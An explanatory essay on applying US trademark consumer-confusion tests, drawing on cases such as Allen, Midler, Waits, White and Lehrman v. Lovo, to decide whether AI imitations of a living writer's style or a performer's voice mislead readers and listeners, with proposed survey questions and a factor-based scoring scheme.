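# Using consumer confusion tests to judge whether AI imitation of a living person misleads

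## How trademark law came to cover imitation of a person

A consumer confusion test checks whether people wrongly believe that a particular company or person made, sponsored or approved something. US courts developed such tests for disputes between sellers over names and labels, and later applied them to advertisements that mimicked actors and singers. AI models can now produce a column that reads like a known columnist's, or a narration in an actor's voice, on request. Such output imitates a living person whether or not that person's name is attached. Whether it misleads depends on what readers and listeners come to believe, which trademark judges have assessed for decades.

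### Trademarks and confusion

A trademark is a word, name, logo or other device that lets buyers recognise whose goods they are buying. A shopper who liked a sauce can find the same maker's sauce again by its label. Justice Felix Frankfurter called the trademark "a merchandising shortcut" in a 1942 Supreme Court opinion. The shortcut fails if a rival can put a deceptively similar label on a different sauce. Trademark law therefore protects buyers from deception, and it also protects the owner, whose mark has commercial value because the public trusts it. In *Allen v. National Video, Inc.* (1985), the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York used Frankfurter's passage to extend trademark reasoning to a film director's face.

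The central test is likelihood of confusion, meaning whether an appreciable number of ordinarily careful buyers would probably be mistaken about who made or approved the goods. Judges usually decide by weighing a list of factors, including how well known the mark is and how closely the two items resemble each other. A claimant who only wants an order to stop the use does not have to prove that anyone was actually fooled. The Southern District of New York noted in Allen's case, however, that the statute at issue required a claimant to prove actual deception to recover damages.

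People can be mistaken about who made something or about who approved it. In a 1979 case, the star of an X-rated film wore a uniform confusingly similar to that of the Dallas Cowboys Cheerleaders. The appeals court rejected the film company's narrow idea of confusion. It held that the public didn't have to think the Cheerleaders had produced the film, only that they had "sponsored or otherwise approved the use" of the uniform. For a piece of writing or a recording that imitates someone, an authorship belief is the belief that the imitated person wrote or spoke it. An approval belief is the belief that she licensed it, endorsed it or took part in it, and people can hold that belief while knowing that somebody or something else did the work.

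### A lookalike with a video card

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, covers more than registered marks. In the 1980s it prohibited false descriptions and false designations of origin attached to goods or services in interstate commerce. Courts had already applied it to people's names. In 1968 Theodor Geisel, the children's author known as Dr. Seuss, invoked it against doll makers who had falsely implied his approval. A claim that someone has used a person's identity to suggest a connection or approval that does not exist is called a false endorsement claim.

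Woody Allen's case was harder, because the advertiser used neither his name nor his photograph. In 1984 National Video, a rental chain, ran a magazine advertisement in which Phil Boroff, an actor whose agent supplied celebrity doubles, played a customer with tousled hair and heavy black glasses. He leaned on the counter, holding up the chain's V.I.P. card, with cassettes of Allen's films *Annie Hall* and *Bananas* beside him. Allen sued under New York's privacy statute and section 43(a). The defendants conceded that they had meant to evoke him, but said the picture showed a devoted Woody Allen fan enjoying star treatment, and that a knowing viewer would get the joke.

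New York's privacy statute covered the use of a person's "portrait or picture". Chief Judge Constance Baker Motley saw an "almost metaphysical question" in deciding when one man's face legally becomes another's. She could rule for Allen under the statute without a trial only if she concluded that most people able to recognise him would probably take the photograph for a picture of him. She was not prepared to conclude that, and left the privacy claim undecided. The Section 43(a) claim was easier to decide, because even readers who realised the photograph showed a look-alike might suppose that Allen was "somehow involved in" the business or approved of it. She found a likelihood of confusion about his endorsement or involvement and ruled for him on that claim without a trial.

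Two details of the ruling bear on how to measure confusion. One version of the advertisement credited the agency, in tiny print, for a "celebrity double". Motley thought most readers would miss the line, and that those who noticed it would learn only that the man was a double. They could still believe that Allen had approved the advertisement. At oral argument, Allen's side also produced a consumer survey, which it said proved that many people had mistaken Boroff for Allen. The defendants attacked the survey's design, and Motley, who shared some of their concerns, declined to rely on it. Her finding about what the public would believe therefore rested on her own weighing of the factors, without usable evidence from the public.

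Her narrow order let Boroff keep working as a lookalike wherever the context made it completely clear that he was one and that Allen had nothing to do with the project.

### Two singers and two kinds of claim

The next cases came from California, where claimants could also invoke the right of publicity, a right to control the commercial use of one's own identity. This right is mostly a matter of state law, and Beebe (2014) stated in *Trademark Law*, a casebook, that no federal right of publicity existed. The same advertisement often gives rise to both a right of publicity claim and a false endorsement claim. Murray (2024) notes in *Deepfakes and Dog Toys* that the right of publicity, unlike false endorsement, does not require a likelihood of confusion, so an advertiser can infringe it without misleading any customers.

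Bette Midler's case depended on that right. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, was making nineteen television commercials around popular songs of the seventies. It asked Midler's manager whether she would take part, and he declined as soon as he heard it was for a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture. Several people told Midler or Hedwig they had thought the singer was Midler.

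The trial judge thought the agency had behaved like "the average thief" but found no law against imitating a voice. On appeal, in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit agreed that California's publicity statute did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. It also found no unfair competition, since Midler did not make commercials. But it revived her suit under California's judge-made law, holding that sellers commit a wrong if they deliberately imitate the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product. That wrong is misappropriation, the taking of something valuable that belongs to someone else. Listeners' mistakes helped to show how good the imitation was, but the court did not make confusion part of the rule, and it said it was not condemning every vocal imitation in advertising. The case went back for trial, and the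 University of Oregon course page *Right to Publicity* lists an award of $400,000.

Midler had also tried to add a false endorsement claim, but the trial judge refused it because it came too late. Tom Waits brought both claims from the start. Waits, a gravelly-voiced singer, had said publicly for years that artists should not do commercials. In 1988 Frito-Lay and its agency, Tracy-Locke, advertised a new flavour of Doritos with a radio spot modelled on his song "Step Right Up", a parody of salesmanship. Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation, sang it. The agency's executive producer worried about the law and recorded a second version with a different singer, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's, and more than 250 stations broadcast it.

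A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensatory and $2 million in punitive damages for misappropriation of his voice, and $100,000 for false endorsement. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit struck out the $100,000 because it paid him twice for the same services, and upheld the rest. The court also settled, for the western states in its jurisdiction, that a singer could bring a false endorsement claim over an imitated voice. By then Congress had rewritten section 43(a) to refer expressly to confusion about the "origin, sponsorship, or approval" of goods.

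The instructions to that jury are more useful to an evaluator than the sums awarded. On false endorsement, the jurors had to consider whether ordinary consumers would be confused about whether Waits sang on the commercial (the authorship belief) and whether he endorsed the product (the approval belief). They could take into account his singing style, songwriting style and manner of presentation. On misappropriation, the trial judge told them to consider only his voice, and both sides accepted that nobody owns a style. Style was therefore not protected in itself, but the jurors could still consider whether it might mislead listeners. Because a written imitation has style but no audible voice, false endorsement is the closer model for text.

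One jury instruction made the claims harder to distinguish. The trial judge told the jurors that even for misappropriation, listeners familiar with Waits must have believed he was performing, not just been reminded of him. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that this effectively added an actual confusion requirement to the Midler rule, but declined to say whether that was correct.

### A robot in a blond wig

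Vanna White turned the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Samsung ran a series of humorous magazine advertisements set in the future, one of which showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery, posed beside the show's game board, with the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Samsung and its agency called it the "Vanna White" ad. Unlike other celebrities in the series, White had neither agreed to appear nor been paid. She sued under California's publicity statute, its judge-made right of publicity and section 43(a), and lost on all three claims before trial.

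On appeal, the Ninth Circuit's *White v. Samsung Electronics America Inc.* (1992) revived two of White's three claims. The court held that a machine with mechanical features was not her "likeness" under the statute. But the judge-made right protected her identity however an advertiser evoked it, and the set, pose and dress together pointed only to her. On section 43(a), the majority held that a jury should decide whether readers would think White was endorsing Samsung's video recorders. It stressed that the facts were unusual. Readers would have correctly assumed that the other celebrities in the series had been paid to appear, and might have assumed the same of her.

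Judge Arthur Alarcón dissented. He accepted that the robot would remind anyone of White, but wrote that "No one could reasonably confuse the two." He was plainly right about identity, since nobody took the robot for a woman. But the majority was concerned with permission, and a reader could see that the robot was a machine and still wrongly believe that White had agreed to the advertisement. His other objection, that White wanted damages but had offered no evidence that the advertisement had deceived anybody, is harder to dismiss.

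In 1994 a jury awarded White $403,000, according to the University of Oregon. *Litigating the Claims* (Tushnet, 2018) contains notes of a conference talk in which the lawyer Rick Kurnit recounted litigating the case. According to the notes, every juror regularly watched the show, and the jury found that the robot was White, that she was endorsing the product, and that the false endorsement claim was worth more than the publicity claim. The product appears in the notes as a television, but Samsung was selling a video recorder, so the notes are better evidence of the gist than of the details.

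Courts can also rule differently on the two claims. John Facenda narrated football films for decades, and his estate sued over a later commercial use of his voice. The trial judge ruled for the estate on both claims. The appeals court upheld the right of publicity ruling but set aside the false endorsement ruling, according to Filewrapper, a legal website.

### How a model imitates someone

To imitate Midler, Young & Rubicam needed a singer who had sung with her for ten years. An AI model can imitate a person with much less exposure to them, and there are several ways to make it do so.

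The simplest way to make a language model imitate a person is to name them in the prompt. The model builds text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities that depend on the words before it, and a famous name shifts those probabilities towards the phrasing that accompanied the name in the training data. This works well for writers whose work is all over the internet and poorly for obscure ones. To imitate an obscure writer, a user can paste samples into the prompt, say half a dozen articles, and ask for another in the same manner. The samples affect only that conversation and leave the model unchanged. A developer can go further and fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a large body of the person's work. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers, so the style appears without samples or reminders.

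Imitating a voice requires different software. A voice cloning system uses recordings of a speaker to read any text aloud in a copy of that voice, including sentences the speaker never said. One vendor advertised this feature before two voice actors sued it in the Southern District of New York (*Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, 2025).

### An invented columnist

Suppose a living newspaper columnist has written about her city twice a week for twenty years and still does. Her regular readers know her short opening sentences, her running feud with the bus company, and the remark overheard in a queue that ends each piece. A man who follows her work asks a chatbot to write 700 words in her style about a plan to close a branch library, and he gives her name in the prompt. He likes the result and posts it on a neighbourhood website, with no byline and no notice that a model wrote it. The columnist did not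 license the text and does not know about it.

Her legal position is weak. Allen, Midler, Waits and White all objected to advertisements, and the column advertises nothing. *Is GenAI allowed to produce outputs “in the style of” a human artist?*, a Knowing Machines explainer last updated in November 2025, answers "Probably yes" to whether a model may write in a living artist's style. Copyright covers particular works rather than a general style, and the right of publicity usually protects the person rather than what she creates. According to the explainer, a trademark claim may still be possible if most consumers connect the style with the artist by name and the output confuses them about who made what.

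Her readers may still have the facts wrong. One sees the queue and the bus company and assumes that she wrote the piece for the website as a favour. Another has read that newspapers are experimenting with AI, decides that a machine wrote it, and assumes that she agreed to it. A third thinks it is a decent impression of her by somebody with spare time. He is reminded of her but not confused.

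## Deciding which false belief to test for

Before drafting any question, the evaluator has to decide whom the imitation might mislead and what false belief they might form. Of the columnist's three readers, one is wrong about who wrote the library column, one is wrong about whether she agreed to it, and one has only noticed a likeness. All three would say yes if asked whether the column "seems like hers", so their answers would not show which of them had been misled, or about what.

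### Four responses to an imitation

A reader who says "this resembles her" is correct, because the man asked the chatbot to write in her style and it did. An evaluator who counted such readers as confused would be measuring how good the imitation is rather than whether it misleads.

An AI imitation can be very close without giving anyone a false belief. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT new image tools, and people posted large numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the animation house of the Japanese director Hayao Miyazaki. The legal scholar Katrina Geddes, in *The New Art Forgers*, writes that nobody thought Miyazaki had drawn them, because the press had widely covered ChatGPT's role. She cites no survey, but her claim is probably true of the family pictures people posted. Geddes believes the pictures still harmed the studio by making its distinctive look common. A confusion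 test would not detect this harm, because the harm does not depend on a false belief.

Remarks about likeness are also hard to interpret after the fact. Kenjiro Tsuda, a Japanese voice actor, went to court over a TikTok account that used an AI clone of his voice to narrate more than 180 videos. The Tokyo District Court treated the use as an infringement of his publicity rights, pointing to the obvious intention to exploit his voice's commercial appeal. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that viewers often commented on the similarity. Someone who says the narrator sounds like Tsuda may believe it is Tsuda, or may be admiring a clone. An evaluator would have to find out what the viewers meant before citing their comments as evidence of confusion.

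Consumers may believe that a person wrote a work (the authorship belief) or that she approved it (the approval belief). A true belief about authorship can lead to a false one about approval. Geddes recounts a 1948 New York case in which several Russian composers objected to a film about Soviet espionage that used their names and their music, which was out of copyright. Audiences who thought the composers had written the music were right, so a survey about authorship alone would have found no false belief. The composers complained that audiences would also assume they had consented to the film, since the public knows that living composers usually get paid.

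The fourth response, "this tool has her cooperation", concerns the chatbot rather than any particular column. A person who gives it thinks the columnist has an arrangement with the developer, perhaps to supply her archive for a fee. She could have such an arrangement and still detest what the man posted, so an evaluator needs a separate question about it. The belief is understandable. In 2025 the actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey made deals that let the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs replicate their voices, as Yamaguchi notes, and people who have heard of such deals may suppose that any convincing imitation rests on one. The same belief could arise about a product that names real writers, such as the one at issue in the journalist Julia Angwin's suit against the software company Superhuman. Because some imitations are authorized, the evaluator must check the facts before counting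 anyone as mistaken. In the running example, the columnist has no arrangement with the chatbot's developer.

### The customer and the later reader

The false beliefs people may form depend on where they encounter the output. Someone who asks a chatbot to imitate a columnist knows that she did not write the result, but may wrongly suppose that she works with the developer. If the column then appears on a website with no byline or notice of AI use, many readers will not think of a chatbot, and they may well believe that she wrote or approved it.

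The man is the tool's customer and the neighbours are later readers. A developer that surveyed only its customers would find almost nobody with a false belief about authorship, and could announce that its imitations mislead no one. The result would be accurate for the customers but would not cover the neighbours. Surveying only the neighbours would also be a mistake, because they have never seen the chatbot's advertising and their answers cannot show whether it misleads customers about who has cooperated.

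### Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman

The leading American ruling on cloned voices involved both audiences. Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, took the facts from the complaint of Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice-over actors in New York. Strangers hired them through Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace, to record scripts. Sage received $400 for what the buyer called test scripts for radio advertisements, and Lehrman received $1,200 for what he understood to be academic research. Both asked how the buyers would use the recordings and were assured that the use would be strictly limited. The buyers were a Lovo employee and, the actors allege, one of Lovo's founders.

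Lovo sells software that reads text aloud. It cloned both voices and offered them to subscribers under the invented names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. The actors found out in 2023, when they heard what seemed to be Lehrman narrating part of a podcast. Friends and colleagues who heard the episode told them that people would undoubtedly mistake the clone for him.

Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the whole suit before either side had to produce evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint is true and decides whether it amounts to a legal claim. Oetken let some claims proceed and dismissed others, including all the Lanham Act claims. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (right of publicity), Tushnet (2025) had reservations about details but called the opinion "a useful map of the issues".

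The actors argued under section 43(a) that the clones falsely associated them with Lovo. This claim required both a distinctive mark and a likelihood of confusion. Oetken partly agreed with them about the mark. He saw no basis for excluding voices in principle, and he rejected Lovo's argument that only celebrities can bring such claims. A completely unknown person could not bring one, since nobody would infer an endorsement from an unfamiliar voice or face, but Lehrman and Sage had described themselves as well known in their trade.

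Their claim failed because a voice actor's voice is largely the product itself rather than a label on it. Lehrman's clients pay him for qualities such as tone, timbre and delivery. Oetken compared his voice to the photographs in a baseball calendar over which Babe Ruth's daughters had sued and lost. Everyone recognised Ruth, but his picture indicated the calendar's contents rather than its publisher. A voice might count as a mark if listeners mainly used it to identify where a recording came from, but the actors had not alleged that the public treated their voices that way. On this reasoning, it made no difference how many people could recognise their voices.

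Oetken supported the result with a hypothetical in which a new actor happens to sound very like Lehrman. Section 43(a) does not require knowledge or intent, and people can confuse things that are not identical, so if Lehrman's voice were a mark, he could apparently sue the new actor for speaking naturally. Oetken also disliked the idea that people can transfer such rights. He cited a case in which Jacques Cousteau had assigned his rights to the Cousteau Society, which successfully brought section 43(a) claims against his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her business.

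The example of the newcomer is a good reason to be careful about the legal claim, but it doesn't describe Lovo well. According to the actors, Lovo recorded Lehrman, deliberately copied his voice and boasted about how closely its clones matched their originals. Oetken distinguished the lookalike cases on similar grounds, saying that National Video had pretended to be using Woody Allen and had not merely employed someone who resembled him. Lovo's invented names made its conduct look less like pretending, but they would have meant nothing to a podcast listener who knew Lehrman's voice and never heard the name Kyle Snow.

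The hypothetical also shows that a survey can count mistaken listeners but can't determine whether the person who caused the mistake did anything wrong. If an evaluator played listeners a recording of the newcomer, many might say it was Lehrman, and they would be as wrong as listeners who said the same of the clone.

Because the actors had no mark, Oetken did not consider likelihood of confusion. His ruling therefore does not show whether cloned voices fool people.

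Oetken's analysis of false advertising, a separate claim that requires no mark, is closer to the evaluator's problem. The actors had to identify something misleading in Lovo's promotion. But Lovo openly sold the voices as clones, and the actors' own complaint said the service appealed to customers because they did not have to pay an actor or ask for consent. Oetken found no allegation that the advertising had confused any consumer, which he distinguished from confusion caused by hearing the voices "in the wild". The podcast's listeners may have been badly mistaken, but they were not Lovo's customers and had no reason to have seen its advertisements.

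### What survived in *Lovo*

The actors kept their claim under New York's Civil Rights Law, the privacy statute that Allen had used. The statute now covers using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The voice must be recognisable, but nobody has to mistake the clone for the actor. Oetken held that the statute covers digital copies and that Lovo could not avoid it by giving the voices made-up names. Other laws based on consent also don't require asking what the public believed.

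Another surviving claim did depend on a false belief, this one held by Lovo's customers. Lovo had promised its paying subscribers full commercial rights in whatever they generated. If the actors are right, anyone who used the clones commercially without the actors' written consent risked liability under New York law, so subscribers had bought something worth less than they thought. Oetken let the claim proceed under the state's consumer protection statutes. The subscribers' mistake is similar to believing "this tool has her cooperation". A customer who hears that the rights are settled may reasonably infer that the actor agreed, although Lovo's promise did not mention any actor. An evaluator would need to ask about the rights and the agreement separately.

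The actors also kept their contract claims, and Sage kept a copyright claim because Lovo had used part of her recording in its promotion. Oetken refused to let them rewrite the trademark claims, but he let them revise the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its model on their recordings. They did, and by the end of October 2025 Lovo had argued in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the new version was speculative. That dispute has no bearing on what listeners believed. In a separate voice case, a California judge refused in October 2026 to dismiss former NPR host David Greene's suit over a Google AI voice, according to Coats (2026) in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*.

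### A real name on an invented article

Four months after *Lovo*, another judge of the same court let trademark claims over AI output go ahead. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, fourteen news publishers, including the Atlantic, the Guardian and Politico, sued Cohere, a language model developer. They allege that its model Command makes up news articles and attributes them to real publishers, using their registered trademarks, as Thompson Coburn's *Cited and Indicted* (2025) explains. McMahon's *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected Cohere's request to dismiss part of the suit, including the trademark claims. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), she found both trademark infringement and false designation of origin plausible because Cohere displayed the publishers' marks alongside the invented articles. Like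 Oetken, she was judging a complaint, so the ruling does not establish that any reader believed the articles were real.

The two decisions are compatible because the publishers had registered marks, which serve to identify where an article comes from, so they did not face the difficulty that defeated Lehrman and Sage. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* describes a later suit of the same type, in which Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster object to false or incomplete ChatGPT answers that appear beside their names.

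For an evaluator, the more important difference is how the mistake comes about. Someone who has never read the Guardian can mistake an invented article for a real one if it carries the paper's name, even if it sounds nothing like the paper. An unsigned imitation can suggest the columnist only to readers who know her work, and they are also the most likely to notice that something is off, perhaps because the column is too kind to the bus company. If the man had put her name at the top, he would have told all his neighbours something false. Because he left it off, only those who know her work can wrongly conclude that she wrote it, and they have to infer it themselves.

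The two routes can also overlap. In 2023 the author Jane Friedman found books on Amazon that she had not written but that carried her name, imitated her style and covered her usual subjects. Geddes reports that Amazon declined to remove them because she had not registered her name as a trademark, then changed its mind after she went to the press. A buyer who thought the books were Friedman's might have relied on the name, the style or the subject. An evaluator who showed people the finished book could not tell which of these had misled them, and would have to test the style without the name to find out whether style alone misleads.

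### Misattribution and plagiarism

Geddes sees good reasons to protect authorship through trademark law. An author's name serves readers and authors much as the label on a sauce serves shoppers and its maker. Copyright law deals with copying and does little to ensure that buyers know who made what. A trademark claim would also arise only where people were likely to mistake a work's origin, and courts could restrict the remedy to accurate labelling. In a 1980 dispute over a publisher's wish to present a book as mainly Ken Follett's, the court let the publisher keep selling the book with a correct attribution.

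The obstacle is the Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*. Fox had let the copyright lapse on a television series about the Second World War. Dastar edited the series, repackaged it and sold it on video as its own. Lawyers call this reverse passing off. In ordinary passing off, a seller presents its own product as someone else's. The Court ruled against Fox, holding that the "origin" of goods in section 43(a) means the producer of the physical goods, in this case the videos, and not the creator of their content.

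The Court worried that a duty to credit authors would act as a second copyright that never expired, in works the public was free to copy. It also worried that a company copying such a work could be sued for leaving the author's name off or for including it, because a credit can look like an endorsement. Geddes objects that people who buy a documentary care who made it, and that a viewer who found the narration dull would complain to its creator, not to the company that made the tapes. She is right about viewers, but her objection does not address the worry about endless copyright.

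Oetken drew on *Dastar* when he warned that letting performers sue their doppelgangers would create "a cause of action for, in effect, plagiarism". How much that warning counts against Geddes depends on whose name is on the work. Plagiarism means taking credit for someone else's work, whereas a false byline on the library column would give the columnist credit, and blame, for something she did not write. Preventing that would leave other writers free to use short openings and overheard remarks under their own names. The worry about plagiarism is therefore no reason to doubt Geddes's view that existing law probably already covers explicit misattribution of this sort.

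If the man signed the column himself, the columnist would be objecting that he was benefiting from her style without acknowledging it, which is very close to a plagiarism claim. Geddes accepts that *Dastar* rules out a claim against the user in such a case, and thinks it should.

The man did neither, and the unsigned column is the hard case. Geddes classifies work that circulates without a name as a problem of missing credit, for which the law currently offers no remedy. But she also describes an image model trained on the drawings of Kim Jung Gi, a South Korean illustrator, which a developer released after his death. She warns that fans who came across the model's pictures online might think he drew them. Fans could make that mistake whether or not the pictures carried a name, so an evaluator needs to sort outputs by what people believe rather than by label, as Geddes does.

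The counterpart in print to Oetken's newcomer is a young journalist who grew up reading the columnist and might write enough like her to confuse the same neighbours. Requiring a likelihood of confusion would not protect the journalist, because the confusion would be real. Limiting the remedy to labelling would help, since she could easily sign her own work, but it would still be odd to make an honest writer defend her natural style in court.

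Geddes has become more cautious. In a July 2025 draft of *The New Art Forgers*, she argued that Congress should overturn *Dastar* and let copyright owners sue again over false designations of authorship. The published article recommends leaving *Dastar* in place. She writes that trademark claims would help only creators whom the public already recognises, and that powerful owners might use them to frighten off anyone whose work looked similar. She now wants a narrower rule that applies only to AI. Developers would have to use an output's metadata, the descriptive information attached to it, to disclose the copyrighted works they trained on.

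Such a rule would give the columnist some credit, but it would not tell the neighbours who wrote the column. Readers who learned that the model had trained on her work might also wrongly conclude that she had agreed to it, much as the Supreme Court feared that a credit would look like an endorsement.

### Questions for the library column

The table lists a separate question about the unsigned column for each response. Later readers see the column as it appeared on the neighbourhood website. Customers answer after using the chatbot to produce a column in her style.

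| Response | Whom to ask | Question | If the answer is the columnist |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This resembles her" | Later readers | Does this column remind you of any writer's work? If so, whose? | Correct, because the style does resemble hers |
| "She wrote it" (authorship belief) | Later readers | Who, if anyone, do you think wrote this column? | Mistaken, because a chatbot wrote it |
| "She approved it" (approval belief) | Later readers | Do you think anyone besides the person who posted this column approved it or gave permission for it? If so, who? | Mistaken, because she does not know it exists |
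| "This tool has her cooperation" | The tool's customers | Do you think any writer has agreed to let this chatbot imitate their work? If so, who? | Mistaken, because she has no arrangement with the developer |

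## Scoring an imitation against the courts' confusion factors

Asking readers what they believe takes time and money, and a developer may have thousands of outputs to assess. Judges can assess confusion more cheaply by working through a list of factors, and an evaluator can do much the same with a model's output. However, some of the factors make little sense for imitated prose, and the way judges use their lists is a reason not to add up the scores for each factor.

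### Two lists of eight factors

Each US federal appeals court, or circuit, has its own list of six to thirteen confusion factors. Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, examined 331 trial court opinions from 2000 to 2004 that applied such lists, and found that many factors were included because of the particular circumstances of the cases in which they first appeared. For example, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, took its list from a 1961 dispute between Polaroid and a company called Polarad Electronics. Polaroid offered evidence that it might expand into Polarad's market, so likely expansion became a factor. Polarad argued that it kept high standards and had not hurt Polaroid's reputation, so the quality of the defendant's product became another.

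The Ninth Circuit, which decided the Midler, Waits and White cases, takes its list of confusion factors from a 1979 case about boats. In White's case, it adapted the list to celebrities by treating the celebrity's persona as the mark and the reasons for her fame as the goods. Hug (2001) restated the adapted factors in plainer words in *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch*, and Willamette Law Online's *Fifty-Six Hope Road Music v. A.V.E.L.A* (2015) shows that the court was still using them.

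| Polaroid factor | Celebrity version | What to record about a model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | How well the product's intended audience knows the celebrity | How many likely readers or listeners recognise the style or voice |
| Similarity of the marks | Similarity of the likeness to the real person | Closeness in wording, subject and manner, and whether a name appears |
| Closeness of the goods | How the celebrity's fame relates to the product | Transfers badly |
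| Likelihood that the owner will enter the other's market | Likely expansion of the product lines | Transfers badly |
| Actual confusion | Actual confusion | Real mistakes, in people's own words |
| Defendant's good faith | Defendant's intent in selecting the celebrity | Prompt, product design and marketing, outside the score |
| Quality of the defendant's product | None | Leave out |
| Sophistication of the buyers | Likely care of the buyers | How closely people read or listen in that setting |
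| None | Marketing channels | Where and how the output appears |

The Downing case shows how a court applies the celebrity list. Abercrombie & Fitch, a clothing retailer, built its spring 1999 catalogue around surfing. It printed a photograph of surfers at a 1965 championship in Hawaii, with their names but without their permission. The next two pages advertised T-shirts exactly like the ones in the picture. Seven surfers sued and lost before trial, but the Ninth Circuit revived their false endorsement claim because a jury could find that readers would think the surfers endorsed the clothes. Since the photograph and names were genuine, readers could be misled only about the surfers' approval, not their identity.

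Hug relied on a surf historian to assess recognition, who called the men legends in the surfing community, and on an inference that young catalogue readers would know them too. That inference is weak, because a teenager buying a shirt in 1999 may never have heard of the competitors of 1965. The catalogue was the only marketing channel, so Hug used that factor only to identify where to look for confusion. Neither side had discussed the expansion factor. He noted that the factors may not be equally important and do not all apply in every case.

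### What to record about an output

To judge the strength of a style, the evaluator needs to know how many of the people likely to see the output would recognise that style. She could show some of them a few genuine columns with the name removed and ask who wrote them. How unusual the style is matters less, because a computer may be able to identify a columnist by habits that readers wouldn't recognise. Trademark judges also distinguish a mark that is unusual in itself from one that the public knows, and when the two conflict they go by public recognition. Beebe found 23 opinions in which the mark was weak in itself but commercially strong, and in 22 of them the judge counted strength in the owner's favour.

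It also matters whether other writers share the habit being imitated. *Similarity of the Marks* (Kirkpatrick, 2017), a chapter of a legal treatise, quotes a court as saying that buyers who see similar names may think either that both products come from one company or that both companies chose a word that describes something desirable. Similarly, if half the columnists in the country end with an overheard remark, the remark in the queue will suggest a newspaper column but not this particular columnist.

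Similarity needs several entries. Courts compare marks by sound, meaning and appearance, as an ordinary buyer would perceive them. For the library column, the evaluator would separately record wording (the short opening sentences), subject (the bus company and the branch library) and manner (the tone, and the remark in the queue), since an imitation may match the subject but miss the tone. For a voice, she would record accent, pitch and pace, and whether the speaker would plausibly say the words. A byline needs its own entry because it can mislead people who have never read the columnist. Kirkpatrick warns that similarity should not dominate the analysis, since even very similar marks can coexist without confusing anyone.

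The marketing channel becomes the setting in which people find the output, including the site's name and layout, the items around the column, any notice about AI, and how readers arrive. A neighbour who receives a screenshot of the column in a group chat may see none of the signs that it came from a joke site. The evaluator should therefore record where the output first appeared and where copies went.

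How much care the audience takes is harder to observe. Trademark law assumes that buyers look less closely at cheap goods than at expensive ones. Many people will skim a column on a free website, but a resident who uses the branch library every week may read every word. Hug thought a jury could find that young people take little care when buying surf clothes, but cited no evidence about how they shop. The time people spend on the page would be a better basis for a score than a guess about what sort of people they are.

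The last entry records actual mistakes, such as a reader thanking the columnist for the piece or another website quoting it as hers. The evaluator should copy down the words and note whether they show a belief that she wrote the piece, a belief that she approved it, or only an awareness of the likeness. The surfers produced statements from several people who had believed the surfers were endorsing the merchandise. The colleagues who told Lehrman that people would mistake the clone for him were only predicting what others would think, so their remarks are weaker evidence. If the column has only just been published, an empty entry is little evidence that it doesn't mislead readers.

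### Goods, expansion and quality

Closeness of goods helps a court decide whether buyers would connect a brand of stethoscope with a brand of bandage, but it does little to distinguish one language model output from another. A columnist's imitators mostly produce columns, so nearly every output would get the same high score. The exceptions, such as a birthday poem in her style, already get a low score for similarity of subject. It is also unclear whether the goods are the column, as they are for the neighbours, or the chatbot, as they are for a customer wondering whether the columnist has a deal with the developer.

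The likely expansion factor transfers even worse to AI imitation. In Polaroid's case, the court asked whether the trademark's owner might enter the other company's market, whereas Hug looked for evidence that the retailer would use the photograph to sell more products. Among the 217 opinions Beebe counted from circuits that included this factor, trial judges left it out of 57 and called it irrelevant in another 44. In 20 of those 44, they still counted it towards confusion because the two companies already competed and had no gap to cross. An evaluator might reasonably wonder whether neighbours think the columnist would write for a website, but she should ask them in a survey.

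The quality factor can count in either direction. Some judges reason that a shoddy product will damage the owner's reputation, while others reason that a product of similar quality is easier to mistake for the owner's. Beebe called the factor "utterly pliable". For an imitation, quality is useful only as a measure of how well the writing matches the columnist's, which the similarity entries already cover.

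### Whose intent?

The user, the developer and the operator may each have intentions worth recording, and their intentions may differ. The user writes the prompt. The developer trains the model and advertises what it can do. The operator, which may be a different company, designs the product through which the user reaches the model.

The man who requested the library column named the columnist and asked for her style, which shows that he wanted a resemblance but not that he wanted anyone to be fooled. Asking for a column that readers would think she wrote would have shown that. An operator's design can also encourage deception, for instance by offering a menu of living writers and a button that removes the AI notice.

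The allegations against Lovo show why the customer's intent and the company's conduct should be recorded separately. According to the actors' complaint, as the Southern District of New York summarised it, Lovo cautioned customers against using cloned voices to imitate celebrities, advertised savings on commercial voice-overs, and promised in one video that voices were "cloned to near perfection". The actors say that the copy of Lehrman's voice was the software's default. A customer could therefore have published a narration in his voice without having heard of him or meaning to imitate anyone.

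The evaluator does not need a fourth entry for the model. The library column ends with a remark in a queue because of the prompt and the training data, so the evaluator can fully explain the resemblance without assuming that the model wanted to deceive anyone.

None of this should go into the confusion score, because a reader who sees only the column cannot see the prompt. Some judges have made the same point about trademarks. But in practice, a finding of bad faith nearly always decides the case. Beebe looked most closely at 192 opinions on requests for a preliminary injunction (an early order to stop the use) and from trials without a jury. Judges found an intent to confuse in 67 of them, and the trademark's owner won 65 of those.

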